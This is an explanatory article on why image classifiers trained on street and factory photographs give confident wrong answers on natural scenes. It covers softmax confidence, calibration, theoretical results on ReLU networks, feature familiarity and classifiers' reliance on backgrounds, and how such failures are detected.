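# Why vision models trained on street and factory images fail on natural scenes, and how such failures are detected

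## What does it mean for an image to lie outside a model's training data?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A small classifier trained on photographs of city traffic might have three: car, truck and road sign. If someone gives it a photograph of a cloud, it still returns one of these labels because it has no other output, along with a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability and may be close to 1. Models built for streets and factories have this problem with photographs of dunes, hillsides and much else in open country. The research field that addresses it is called out-of-distribution detection.

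The cloud example is made up, but real ones are easy to find. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) includes a photograph of rocks that a network classified as "baseball". The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs, and rocks were not among the network's 1,000 classes. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that adding an "other" class works for the kinds of image developers can foresee, but nobody can supply training examples of everything else a camera might capture.

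### From pixels to a confidence value

Developers train a classifier on photographs that people have labeled. The classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of each photograph, layer by layer, into a vector of numbers called features. Its last layer combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each class. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that the logit of the labeled class rises relative to the others. The network has one logit for each label in the training set and none for anything else.

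To get from logits to something like probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the value for class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gives the cloud logits of 4.0 for "car", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "road sign". Their exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 58.97. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. The classifier would answer "car" with a confidence of about 0.93. Confidence here means the largest softmax value, which much of the literature calls the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

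The 0.93 is the share assigned to "car" out of a total split among only the three listed classes. It measures how far "car" outscored "truck" and "road sign", not the chance that the photograph contains a car. The formula also depends only on the gaps between the logits. Scores of −1.0, −4.0 and −4.5 have the same gaps, so they would also yield 0.93.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same kind of source as the training data and show the same classes. In the broadest sense, all other images are out-of-distribution (OOD). The "distribution" is how likely each combination of image and label is. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between covariate shift, in which the images look different but the set of labels stays the same, and semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Semantic shift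 changes the images too, because the new classes look different.

For the street classifier, a car on a forest track is a case of covariate shift. Bare earth and tree trunks have replaced the asphalt and house fronts, but the correct label is still "car". The cloud is a case of semantic shift, because the classifier has no correct label for it. The line between the two depends on what the labels mean. If a model has a class "road", whether a forest track counts as an unusual road or as something else depends on how the people who labelled the training images understood the word.

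In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a stricter definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), which they did not find in earlier work. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region of image-label pairs contains nearly all of the first and practically none of the second. A car with its label is therefore OOD for a collection of animal pictures. They also give the example of CIFAR-10, whose small images belong to a fixed list of ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, so "mountain" is OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution (ID) for any classifier with a class "dog". Most detection tests follow this convention and reserve "OOD" for images that contain none of the training classes, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applies the term both to new classes and to changes such as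 blur.

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows, in how it looks, or in both. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these two shifts as independent, with an unknown bicycle as an example of the first and night-time use as an example of the second. A cloud that fills the frame differs greatly from street and factory images in both ways.

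A good system should label the car on the forest track "car", but for the cloud it should decline to answer or pass the image to a person. In practice, the system scores each image and rejects those that fall below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe the same ideal, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many applications need a model to cope with mild covariate shift, not merely flag it. But the two demands conflict. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the detection methods then available relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily reject familiar classes in unfamiliar surroundings, such as the car on the forest track.

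The rule has exceptions. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where developers may want a model to reject any image that departs from the training distribution, even if its class is on the list. Factory inspection reverses the rule, because the product is always the same and the system is meant to detect visual changes such as a scratch on its surface. The rule is harder to apply to street models. At night the classes remain familiar but accuracy is likely to drop, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives this as a reason to detect covariate shift as well. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial. Arguably the decision should depend on accuracy, so that a system rejects images of cars on forest tracks only when it no longer labels them correctly.

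### Near and far

Researchers further divide OOD images into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), an earlier version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also have an obviously different style. A near-OOD image for the street classifier might be a roadside boulder, filmed by the same car-mounted camera in the same daylight, with no vehicle or sign in view. An aerial photo of a dune crest with no road in view would be far-OOD. The classifier should refuse to label either image, but the boulder is probably harder to detect as OOD because everything around it resembles the training data.

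For small datasets, the division between near and far follows image content. Zhang and colleagues put photographs of scenes in the far group for CIFAR-10, together with handwritten digits and surface textures, because these differ from CIFAR's object images in both meaning and low-level statistics. They found this impractical for ImageNet, whose 1,000 varied classes make it hard to say which new classes are near and which are far, so they sorted the test collections by how difficult they were for detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that grouping. A finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect for an ImageNet classifier therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined, and the label "far" does not show how little a photograph resembles the training images.

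### Calibration

If a classifier's confidence were a trustworthy probability, a user could act on it directly. The name for this property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a simple count: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same at every level of confidence, or

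P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p, for all p from 0 to 1.

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

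Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. Developers choose T using labelled validation images. With T = 2, the invented logits for the cloud become 2.0, 0.5 and 0.25, and the confidence in "car" falls from 0.93 to about 0.72. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution.

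Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They took classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low under slight distortion, but the error grew markedly as the distortion became stronger. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that error also grew with distortion in all the models it compared, even after temperature scaling. The distortions are artificial and leave the labels valid, so these results concern only covariate shift. Blurring a photograph is also a modest change compared with moving from a city street to a mountainside.

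Under semantic shift, a softmax classifier cannot be calibrated even in principle. A cloud has no true label among car, truck and road sign, so a classifier with only those three classes gets every photograph of a cloud wrong, and its confidence would have to be zero to match its accuracy. Softmax cannot produce zero confidence, because its three outputs are positive and sum to 1, so the largest is always at least a third. The classifier is therefore always overconfident about clouds, and good calibration on street images has no bearing on whether its confidence is 0.35 or 0.95. When Ovadia and colleagues tested models for handwritten digits on a dataset with none of the digit classes, most of the methods they compared gave high-confidence answers.

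To study calibration under covariate shift, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including wildlife-camera images from new locations and medical scans from new machines. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images than models trained from scratch. Adding unrelated texture photographs to the calibration set, about one for every ten familiar images, also improved single models' calibration on shifted images, but often worsened it on familiar ones.

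Model size alone does not seem to explain the gain. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, but later work summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) links larger models and larger pretraining collections to better calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues separated the two factors and attributed the improvement to pretraining. Every shifted image in their tests still belonged to a listed class, so the results do not show whether pretraining helps with the cloud, which belongs to none.

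### How the training photographs differ from landscapes

Cityscapes, a widely used dataset for street models, shows how narrow a range of scenes training images can cover. Its creators filmed from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German, during spring, summer and fall. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) explains that they deliberately left out heavy rain and snow, and *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) notes that the frames show daytime scenes in good weather. The creators picked 5,000 frames by hand for detailed labelling, looking for varied objects, backgrounds and layouts. The other 20,000, which have coarser labels, were taken at intervals of 20 seconds or 20 metres of driving. Because the camera was always on a vehicle, the road usually runs away from it in the lower part of the frame, with buildings or parked vehicles at the sides.

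A landscape photographer can stand anywhere, point the camera at the sky or the ground, wait for fog or the last light of the day, and leave out distinct objects. Sand, foliage and cloud can also fill the whole picture with an irregular pattern that has almost no outlines, whereas asphalt, glass and painted metal have smooth areas with hard edges. Some street datasets, such as Mapillary Vistas, are more varied than Cityscapes. The 25,000 images in Mapillary Vistas come from many photographers using phones and other cameras, but they still show streets.

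Whether an image lies outside a model's training data depends as much on the label list as on the pictures. Cityscapes has 30 classes in eight groups, one of which is sky. Models trained on it usually perform semantic segmentation, which means they label every pixel instead of the image as a whole. Such a model can correctly label a cloud "sky". The same photograph may therefore be a semantic shift for the three-class classifier but only a covariate shift, or hardly a shift at all, for a Cityscapes model.

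Factory images cover an even narrower range. Yang and colleagues describe industrial defect detection as covering one set of assembly lines for one specific product. The camera typically stays at a fixed distance from the part, the lighting is constant, and the part fills most of the frame. Many inspection systems also have no list of object classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that defects are rare. Developers therefore train mainly on intact products, and the system labels each image either "normal" or "abnormal". The correct label for a photograph of a hillside would be "abnormal", but that label would not distinguish the hillside from a cracked bottle.

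Much of the evidence on detection comes from ImageNet, which is neither urban nor industrial. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes its images as object-centric, meaning that a typical picture has one animal or thing as its subject. The viewpoints and lighting vary far more than in Cityscapes or on an assembly line, and the list of classes is much longer. ImageNet also includes some landscapes, such as seashore, so a photograph of a beach can be in-distribution for an ImageNet classifier and far outside the distribution of a street model. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) notes that SUN, a collection of scene photographs, shares some categories with ImageNet, and that the standard test therefore uses 50 selected nature categories, including forests and icebergs. Any remaining overlap would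 distort the scores. A detection result on forests for an ImageNet model is at best indirect evidence about a model trained only on traffic or bottles.

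## Why can a classifier be confident about an image that fits none of its classes?

Training does not penalize a classifier for being confident about clouds. It adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for each training photograph is the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the labelled class. Suppose a photograph of a car produces the same logits as the cloud in the earlier example. The softmax value for "car" is 0.926, so the loss is −ln 0.926, or about 0.08. With a softmax value of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. Widening the gap between the logit for "car" and the other two logits always lowers the loss further, even once the network labels every training photograph correctly.

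*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2020) offers a simple explanation of overconfidence. The training loss controls the probability of a label given an image only where there are training images. Elsewhere, that probability is unregulated and unstable.

The features are similarly limited because, according to Dietterich (2024) in *AI in Open Worlds*, supervised deep learning learns only those sufficient to separate the known classes. Detecting wheels, rooflines and flat printed surfaces may be enough to tell cars, trucks and road signs apart. A feature for sand ripples would not lower the loss, so training does not favor one. A photograph of a dune therefore reaches the last layer as a mixture of responses from features useful for vehicles and signs. Li, Lu and colleagues start from the same point when they argue that detectors built on such features answer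 the wrong question.

Softmax then uses only the differences between the logits, so their overall level is lost. Adding 8 to every logit for the cloud image multiplies each exponential by exp(8), which cancels in the division and leaves the confidence at 0.93. An image with high logits for all three classes can therefore get the same confidence as an image with low logits for all three.

The loss also stays the same when all the logits shift by the same amount, but ordinary training limits how far they can shift together. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) point out in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that their networks started with weights close to zero and were trained throughout with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As a result, the weights connecting any one feature to all the classes added up to almost zero. In such a network, a feature that raises one logit must lower others, so all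 three logits could hardly rise by 8 together. A high top logit therefore usually comes with a wide gap between it and the other logits.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar examples

Li and Hoiem measured how often a network is confidently wrong about unfamiliar kinds of examples that still belong to one of its classes. They trained an 18-layer network to classify faces as male or female, using people aged 18 to 59. It mislabelled 2.8% of test faces in that age range and 14.7% of faces outside it. Its confidence did not fall in line with its accuracy, so a user could not have relied on it to allow for the errors. The expected calibration error rose from 0.013 to 0.109, and predictions made with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for the unfamiliar ages.

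A test with cats and dogs gave a similar result. The network was trained on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on those breeds to 9.5% on 8 breeds it had not seen. It labelled some cats "dog" with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Calibration error rose much less, from 0.005 to 0.010, when the "unfamiliar" images were a second collection of internet photographs showing the same 20 kinds of object.

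Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar faces, breeds and animal species by 20%, 23% and 37%. Averaging the predictions of ten temperature-scaled networks reduced it by 29%, 46% and 57%. Much of the error remained because developers choose the temperature using familiar images, and Li and Hoiem found that this value was too low for unfamiliar ones. They also tried raising the temperature for images that a novelty detector picked out, but the familiar validation images contained too little novelty to set the size of the increase, which usually came out as zero.

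All these images had a correct label available, because Li and Hoiem deliberately left out cases such as a pizza shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Their results therefore apply to the car on the forest track, but only indirectly to the cloud.

### Why scaling an input drives confidence to 1

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a common type of network, almost every direction away from the origin (the input whose values are all zero) contains inputs that the network classifies with confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

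The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so the logits are an affine function of the pixels, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many patterns, which divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own affine function. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual pooling layers preserve this structure.

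Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The input moves outwards from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves, and that region must extend to infinity. There, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

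where v_k holds the region's weights for class k and a_k is its constant. The constants stay the same as α grows, while the differences between the weighted sums grow in proportion to α. If k is the class with the largest v_k · x, its softmax value is

p_k = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−α (v_k − v_j) · x − (a_k − a_j))]

with the sum running over all other classes j. Every exponent falls without limit as α increases, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

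If a classifier has two classes whose logits differ by 0.5α, where α is the scale, its confidence is 1 / [1 + exp(−0.5α)]. Increasing the scale from 2 to 10 raises the logit gap from 1 to 5 and the confidence from 0.73 to 0.993, although the input has no new content. Temperature scaling only increases the scale needed to reach a given confidence. With T = 2, the same classifier reaches 0.993 at a scale of 20.

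The theorem holds for "almost any" direction because two classes could tie for the largest v_k · x, though only for a negligible set of inputs. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition and think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

### A classifier that becomes unsure with distance

High confidence far from the data is not a property of classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial-basis-function (RBF) networks, which compute the logit of class k from the distance between the input and each training example x_l:

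z_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

The c_kl are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Every exponential, and therefore every logit, is close to zero far from all training examples. Softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K, or a third for the three-class street classifier.

They also calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. All softmax values lie within ε of 1/K if

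r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)]

For an invented network with three classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.42 keeps all three values within 0.01 of one third. Hein and colleagues call achieving the same for a class of neural networks a very important open problem. However, this formula measures distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to what a photograph shows because moving the camera slightly can change almost every pixel of a street scene.

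### What the theorem means for photographs

Multiplying a photograph by α brightens every pixel. Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1, and an ordinary daylight photograph already contains values close to it, so the photograph cannot be moved ten times as far from black. Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. A hillside at normal exposure also lies within the same range of pixel values as a street, so it isn't far away in the theorem's sense.

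To test whether scaling up an image could still produce confident errors, researchers multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images and searched for the smallest factor at which a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had values outside the permitted range, so the researchers clipped all values back into it. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the training set.

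A network can therefore be very confident about a valid image with no recognisable content, but these images are unusual. At a scale of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of uniformly random values to the maximum, leaving a nearly white image with dark or coloured specks. The experiment gives little evidence of how often a network would be this confident about a natural scene.

Many newer networks also fall outside the theorem because they use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. This removes most of the effect of making an input larger. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, they could always construct a training set that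 makes the outputs grow without limit. In their small experiments with one-dimensional data, ordinary networks extended the trend at the edge of the training data as a straight line, while the outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

The proof assumes infinite width and training with squared error, not the cross-entropy loss of a typical classifier. The result also depends on how training proceeds, because Ziomek and colleagues show that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs despite the normalisation. Even bounded logits can produce high confidence. In the two-class example, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, so only a tight bound would be of much use. Vision transformers, a common type of recent image model, use layer normalisation and are not piecewise affine. Neither the theorem of Hein and colleagues nor the result on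 layer normalisation establishes whether they become certain or unsure far from the data.

### Predictions that move towards a constant

Under more realistic changes to an image, confidence often falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach a single constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

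f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here L is the loss, y_i is the label of training example i, and f must be the same for all N examples. For cross-entropy, the best f gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If a third of the street photographs showed cars, a third trucks and a third road signs, f would give each class a probability of one third.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of those datasets. The image tests included CIFAR-10 with added corruptions, ImageNet classes drawn as sketches or in other artistic styles, furniture shown in clip art instead of product photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. Some networks classified their inputs, some predicted a reward for each possible answer, and others predicted a number and its uncertainty.

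The "OOD score" measured how unfamiliar each image test set was. A separate network already trained on ImageNet processed the training and test images, and a simple linear classifier was then fitted to tell the two sets apart. The score was the average probability with which this classifier correctly assigned test images to the test set. A score of 0.5 means the sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separated.

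For classifiers, they measured the distance between a prediction p and the constant q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), which is zero when p and q are equal. They averaged it over the test images. With q at one third per class, the divergence is about 0.79 for the cloud prediction of 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, and about 0.02 for a less certain prediction of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Across datasets, loss functions and network types, the average distance generally fell as the OOD score rose.

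Kang and colleagues propose that the vectors passed from layer to layer have a smaller length, or norm, for unfamiliar images than for training images. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and vectors from training images lie largely along them. Vectors from unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions, so the weights pass on less of the signal, which weakens further with depth. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the output that would minimize training loss if the network had to give the same output for every image.

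With the invented cloud scores, if the feature vector shrinks to half its length and the last layer has no biases, the logits halve and confidence drops to 0.72, just as with a temperature of 2. At a quarter of the length, confidence is 0.53. Shrinking features alone would not explain everything, because in models that also predict their own uncertainty, the predicted variance rose with the shift, whereas a general shrinking of outputs would have lowered it.

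This finding is compatible with the theorem because the two involve different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues make an input larger without changing its pattern, which eventually widens the logit gaps in a ReLU network. Kang and colleagues change the pattern while keeping the image valid, which usually shortens the feature vector and narrows the gaps. Feature vectors also shrank in a 50-layer ImageNet network and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. The only transformer they tested was a text model, so how vision transformers behave is still unknown.

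### When the tendency fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, one of which is adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to cause errors. On handwritten digits, these produced longer feature vectors than the originals and predictions further from the constant. Bendale and Boult had earlier found a related problem with "fooling images", synthetic pictures that mean nothing to a person but get high confidence. A threshold on softmax values helped somewhat with unknown classes but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

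The other exception occurred without an attack, in a network trained to estimate people's ages. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A very unfamiliar image can thus still strongly activate a learned feature.

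All their tests used images with a valid label, so the evidence concerns covariate shift, not images that fit none of the classes, such as photographs of clouds. Their OOD score can also mislead, because a test set consisting of one narrow part of the training data would be easy to distinguish from the whole and would score high even if the network handled it well.

The constant may also be a confident answer. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so its constant is 0.1 for each class, but street and factory data are rarely so balanced. If 90% of the training photographs showed cars, the optimal constant solution would give "car" 0.90. A photograph of a cloud could then produce exactly the constant, with the classifier's confidence falling only from 0.93 to 0.90. For a factory classifier trained on 98 intact bottles for every 2 cracked ones, the constant would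 give "intact bottle" 0.98, even for a photograph of a hillside.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that predict numbers. It treats the drift towards a constant as a counterexample to the view that outputs grow without limit, and limits that view to networks with no normalisation and no bound on their outputs. It calls the drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

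An ordinary classifier returns a label even when its confidence is at its minimum. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task that gave +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class scores (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 on average, so the best fixed response is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as images became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because they had not learned abstaining as a possible answer.

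### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer reached a related explanation by studying images of new classes. Their familiarity hypothesis is that a network's scores can be used to detect a novel object mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects anything new. A class's logit is a weighted sum of feature values. A novel object tends to activate fewer of the features that raise the logit of any known class, so its highest logit is lower.

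Researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, images of the six known classes activated about 10 features above a value of 1, while those of the four new classes activated about 6. To check that the difference came from the objects and not the backgrounds, the researchers trained another network on eight classes of everyday photographs, including dogs, boats and trains. They then blurred only the object in each test image and noted which features changed.

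In the novel photograph with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall against an average known image. Features that become more active when the object is missing and count against the class accounted for 1.1 points, and all other features that responded to the blurring accounted for less than 0.2 points. Across 857 photographs of novel objects, the supporting features explained nearly all the variation in how novel the images appeared.

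Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions and tested them using AUROC, the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random novel one. First, they expected the highest logit, which uses only features relevant to a class, to work better than a distance computed from all features. On CIFAR-10, the logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and the distance 0.597. Second, they expected known objects that were hidden to cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, which is close to guessing. Third, they expected extra training classes to produce more specific features. Adding 80 classes to the 10 known ones raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the original 10 logits.

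The hypothesis also implies that when a photograph contains both a familiar and a novel object, the familiar one activates the usual features and keeps the top logit high. This matters in open country, where any detector that scores the whole image could miss a dune behind a parked car. It could also mistake a car half covered by snow for a novel object.

These experiments tested new classes, whereas those of Kang and colleagues tested new appearances, and both found weaker features for unfamiliar images. However, the experiments on new classes used photographs of objects, and a new class such as "cat" still shares fur, eyes and legs with the known class "dog". A cloud has none of these, so it may activate even fewer familiar features, though it could also activate some by accident.

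### Lower average confidence and confident errors

A classifier can make many confident mistakes even when its average confidence falls. If a street classifier labels 80 of 100 hillside photographs with a confidence of 0.45 and the other 20 with 0.98, its average confidence is 0.56. This is far below a typical value for street images, yet one hillside in five is labeled with near-total confidence.

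Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of normally trained networks and how much their confidence scores overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The last column below gives FPR95, the share of classroom photographs that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of test images of the kind the network was trained on.

| Training images | Mean confidence, own test images | Mean confidence, classrooms | Mean confidence, noise | Classrooms accepted (FPR95) |
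|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.722 | 0.720 | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 | 0.825 | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.592 | 0.614 | 88.7% |

All three networks were less confident about classrooms than about their own test images, as the work on constants and familiar features would suggest. But two thirds of the classroom photographs still passed the CIFAR-10 network's threshold. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, the mean of 0.738 also means that at least 47.6% of the classroom photographs received a wrong label with confidence above 0.5. These figures don't show how many exceeded 0.99.

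Confidence also does not fall steadily as images become stranger. The noise consisted of random values or shuffled pixels, smoothed into blotches, and both CIFAR networks were more confident about it than about classrooms. When Hein and colleagues added such noise to the CIFAR-10 network's training and rewarded equal probabilities for all classes, mean confidence on noise fell to 0.10, the lowest possible value. Mean confidence on classrooms hardly changed, from 0.738 to 0.735. For the house-number network, the same training lowered mean confidence on classrooms from 0.722 to 0.364. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a structure similar to the training images.

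One reason a classifier can be confident about a novel image is that the image resembles a known class. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to confuse new categories with very similar known ones with high confidence. By that account, a camper van should be a greater risk for the street classifier than a cloud. Dietterich and Guyer's measurements show the same effect in the network's features. In the novel photographs that were hardest to detect, the features supporting the predicted class contributed more than in the average known image.

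A street model's confidence on landscapes depends on how often sand, rock or cloud activates the features it associates with its classes. Hein and colleagues did not test a landscape collection, and their small-image networks were very different from a street model. A dune has little in common with a car as an object, which should lower confidence. But the age-estimation network treated scattered noise much like wrinkled skin, and similarly irregular texture can fill an entire photograph of a natural scene.

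## What leads models to see objects in clouds, dunes and fields?

A classifier can learn from anything in the training photographs that helps separate the classes, including the ground behind an object, the texture of its surface or the sky above it. If a landscape has the same ground, texture or sky, the classifier may report the object even when it is absent.

### Backgrounds without the object

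The optics researcher Janelle Shane gave photographs of green, treeless hills to Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service, which tagged sheep in all of them, although none contained any. In her account, posted on her blog AI Weirdness and reprinted by Nautilus as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), Shane suggested that the training photographs labelled "sheep" had mostly shown such hills, so the service had learned to associate the label with the grass.

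The program mislabeled real sheep when their setting or color was unexpected. It labeled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes or in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. Some of the mistakes in Shane's wider collection came from a second program, NeuralTalk2. She inferred the cause from the labels, and her examples don't show how often the errors occur.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a similar example with cows. A commercial labelling service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for cows in an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

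The researchers measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The view from each camera hardly changes, so a classifier can come to depend on it. They trained a classifier for 15 kinds of animal on pictures from 10 locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from those locations and 9 others in the same region. It mislabelled 19.06% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones.

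Cropping each picture to the animal removes most of the background, and a classifier trained on cropped pictures had lower error rates, 8.14% at locations seen in training and 19.56% at new ones. Part of this improvement may have come from small animals filling more of the frame. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the background is probably not the only cause of the gap. Lighting and camera type also differed between locations. Using all the cropped training pictures instead of half, without adding new places, raised accuracy at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%.

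In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much a background alone reveals about the object in a photograph. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as fish, insect and vehicle, and removed the objects. Networks trained only on the remaining backgrounds identified the missing object's class in about 40% to 50% of test pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing.

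Networks trained on complete photographs of the nine classes did almost as well on backgrounds alone, scoring 42% to 46%. Networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12% to 21%. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. In a preliminary check, neither the larger number of classes nor the larger number of pictures seemed to account for it. It is therefore unclear which result applies better to a street classifier with three classes.

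The researchers also cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was lower with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the correct class, by 6 to 14 percentage points for the ImageNet networks and by 13 to 22 points for the nine-class networks. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary scenery would cause the same error.

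Models rely on backgrounds largely because of the pictures they are trained on. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than a normally trained network. Its accuracy was only about 15% when it was shown backgrounds alone. However, it was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background does help identify the object.

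In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested scenes more like Shane's empty hills. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with artificial scenery. Six representative networks still gave the missing object's exact class as their top answer in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses among the 1,000 classes. When the top answer was wrong, it was among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object about a quarter of the time, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. The networks thus tend to label an empty scene as something that usually appears there. Traces of the removed objects could contribute, although the researchers inspected every filled-in picture.

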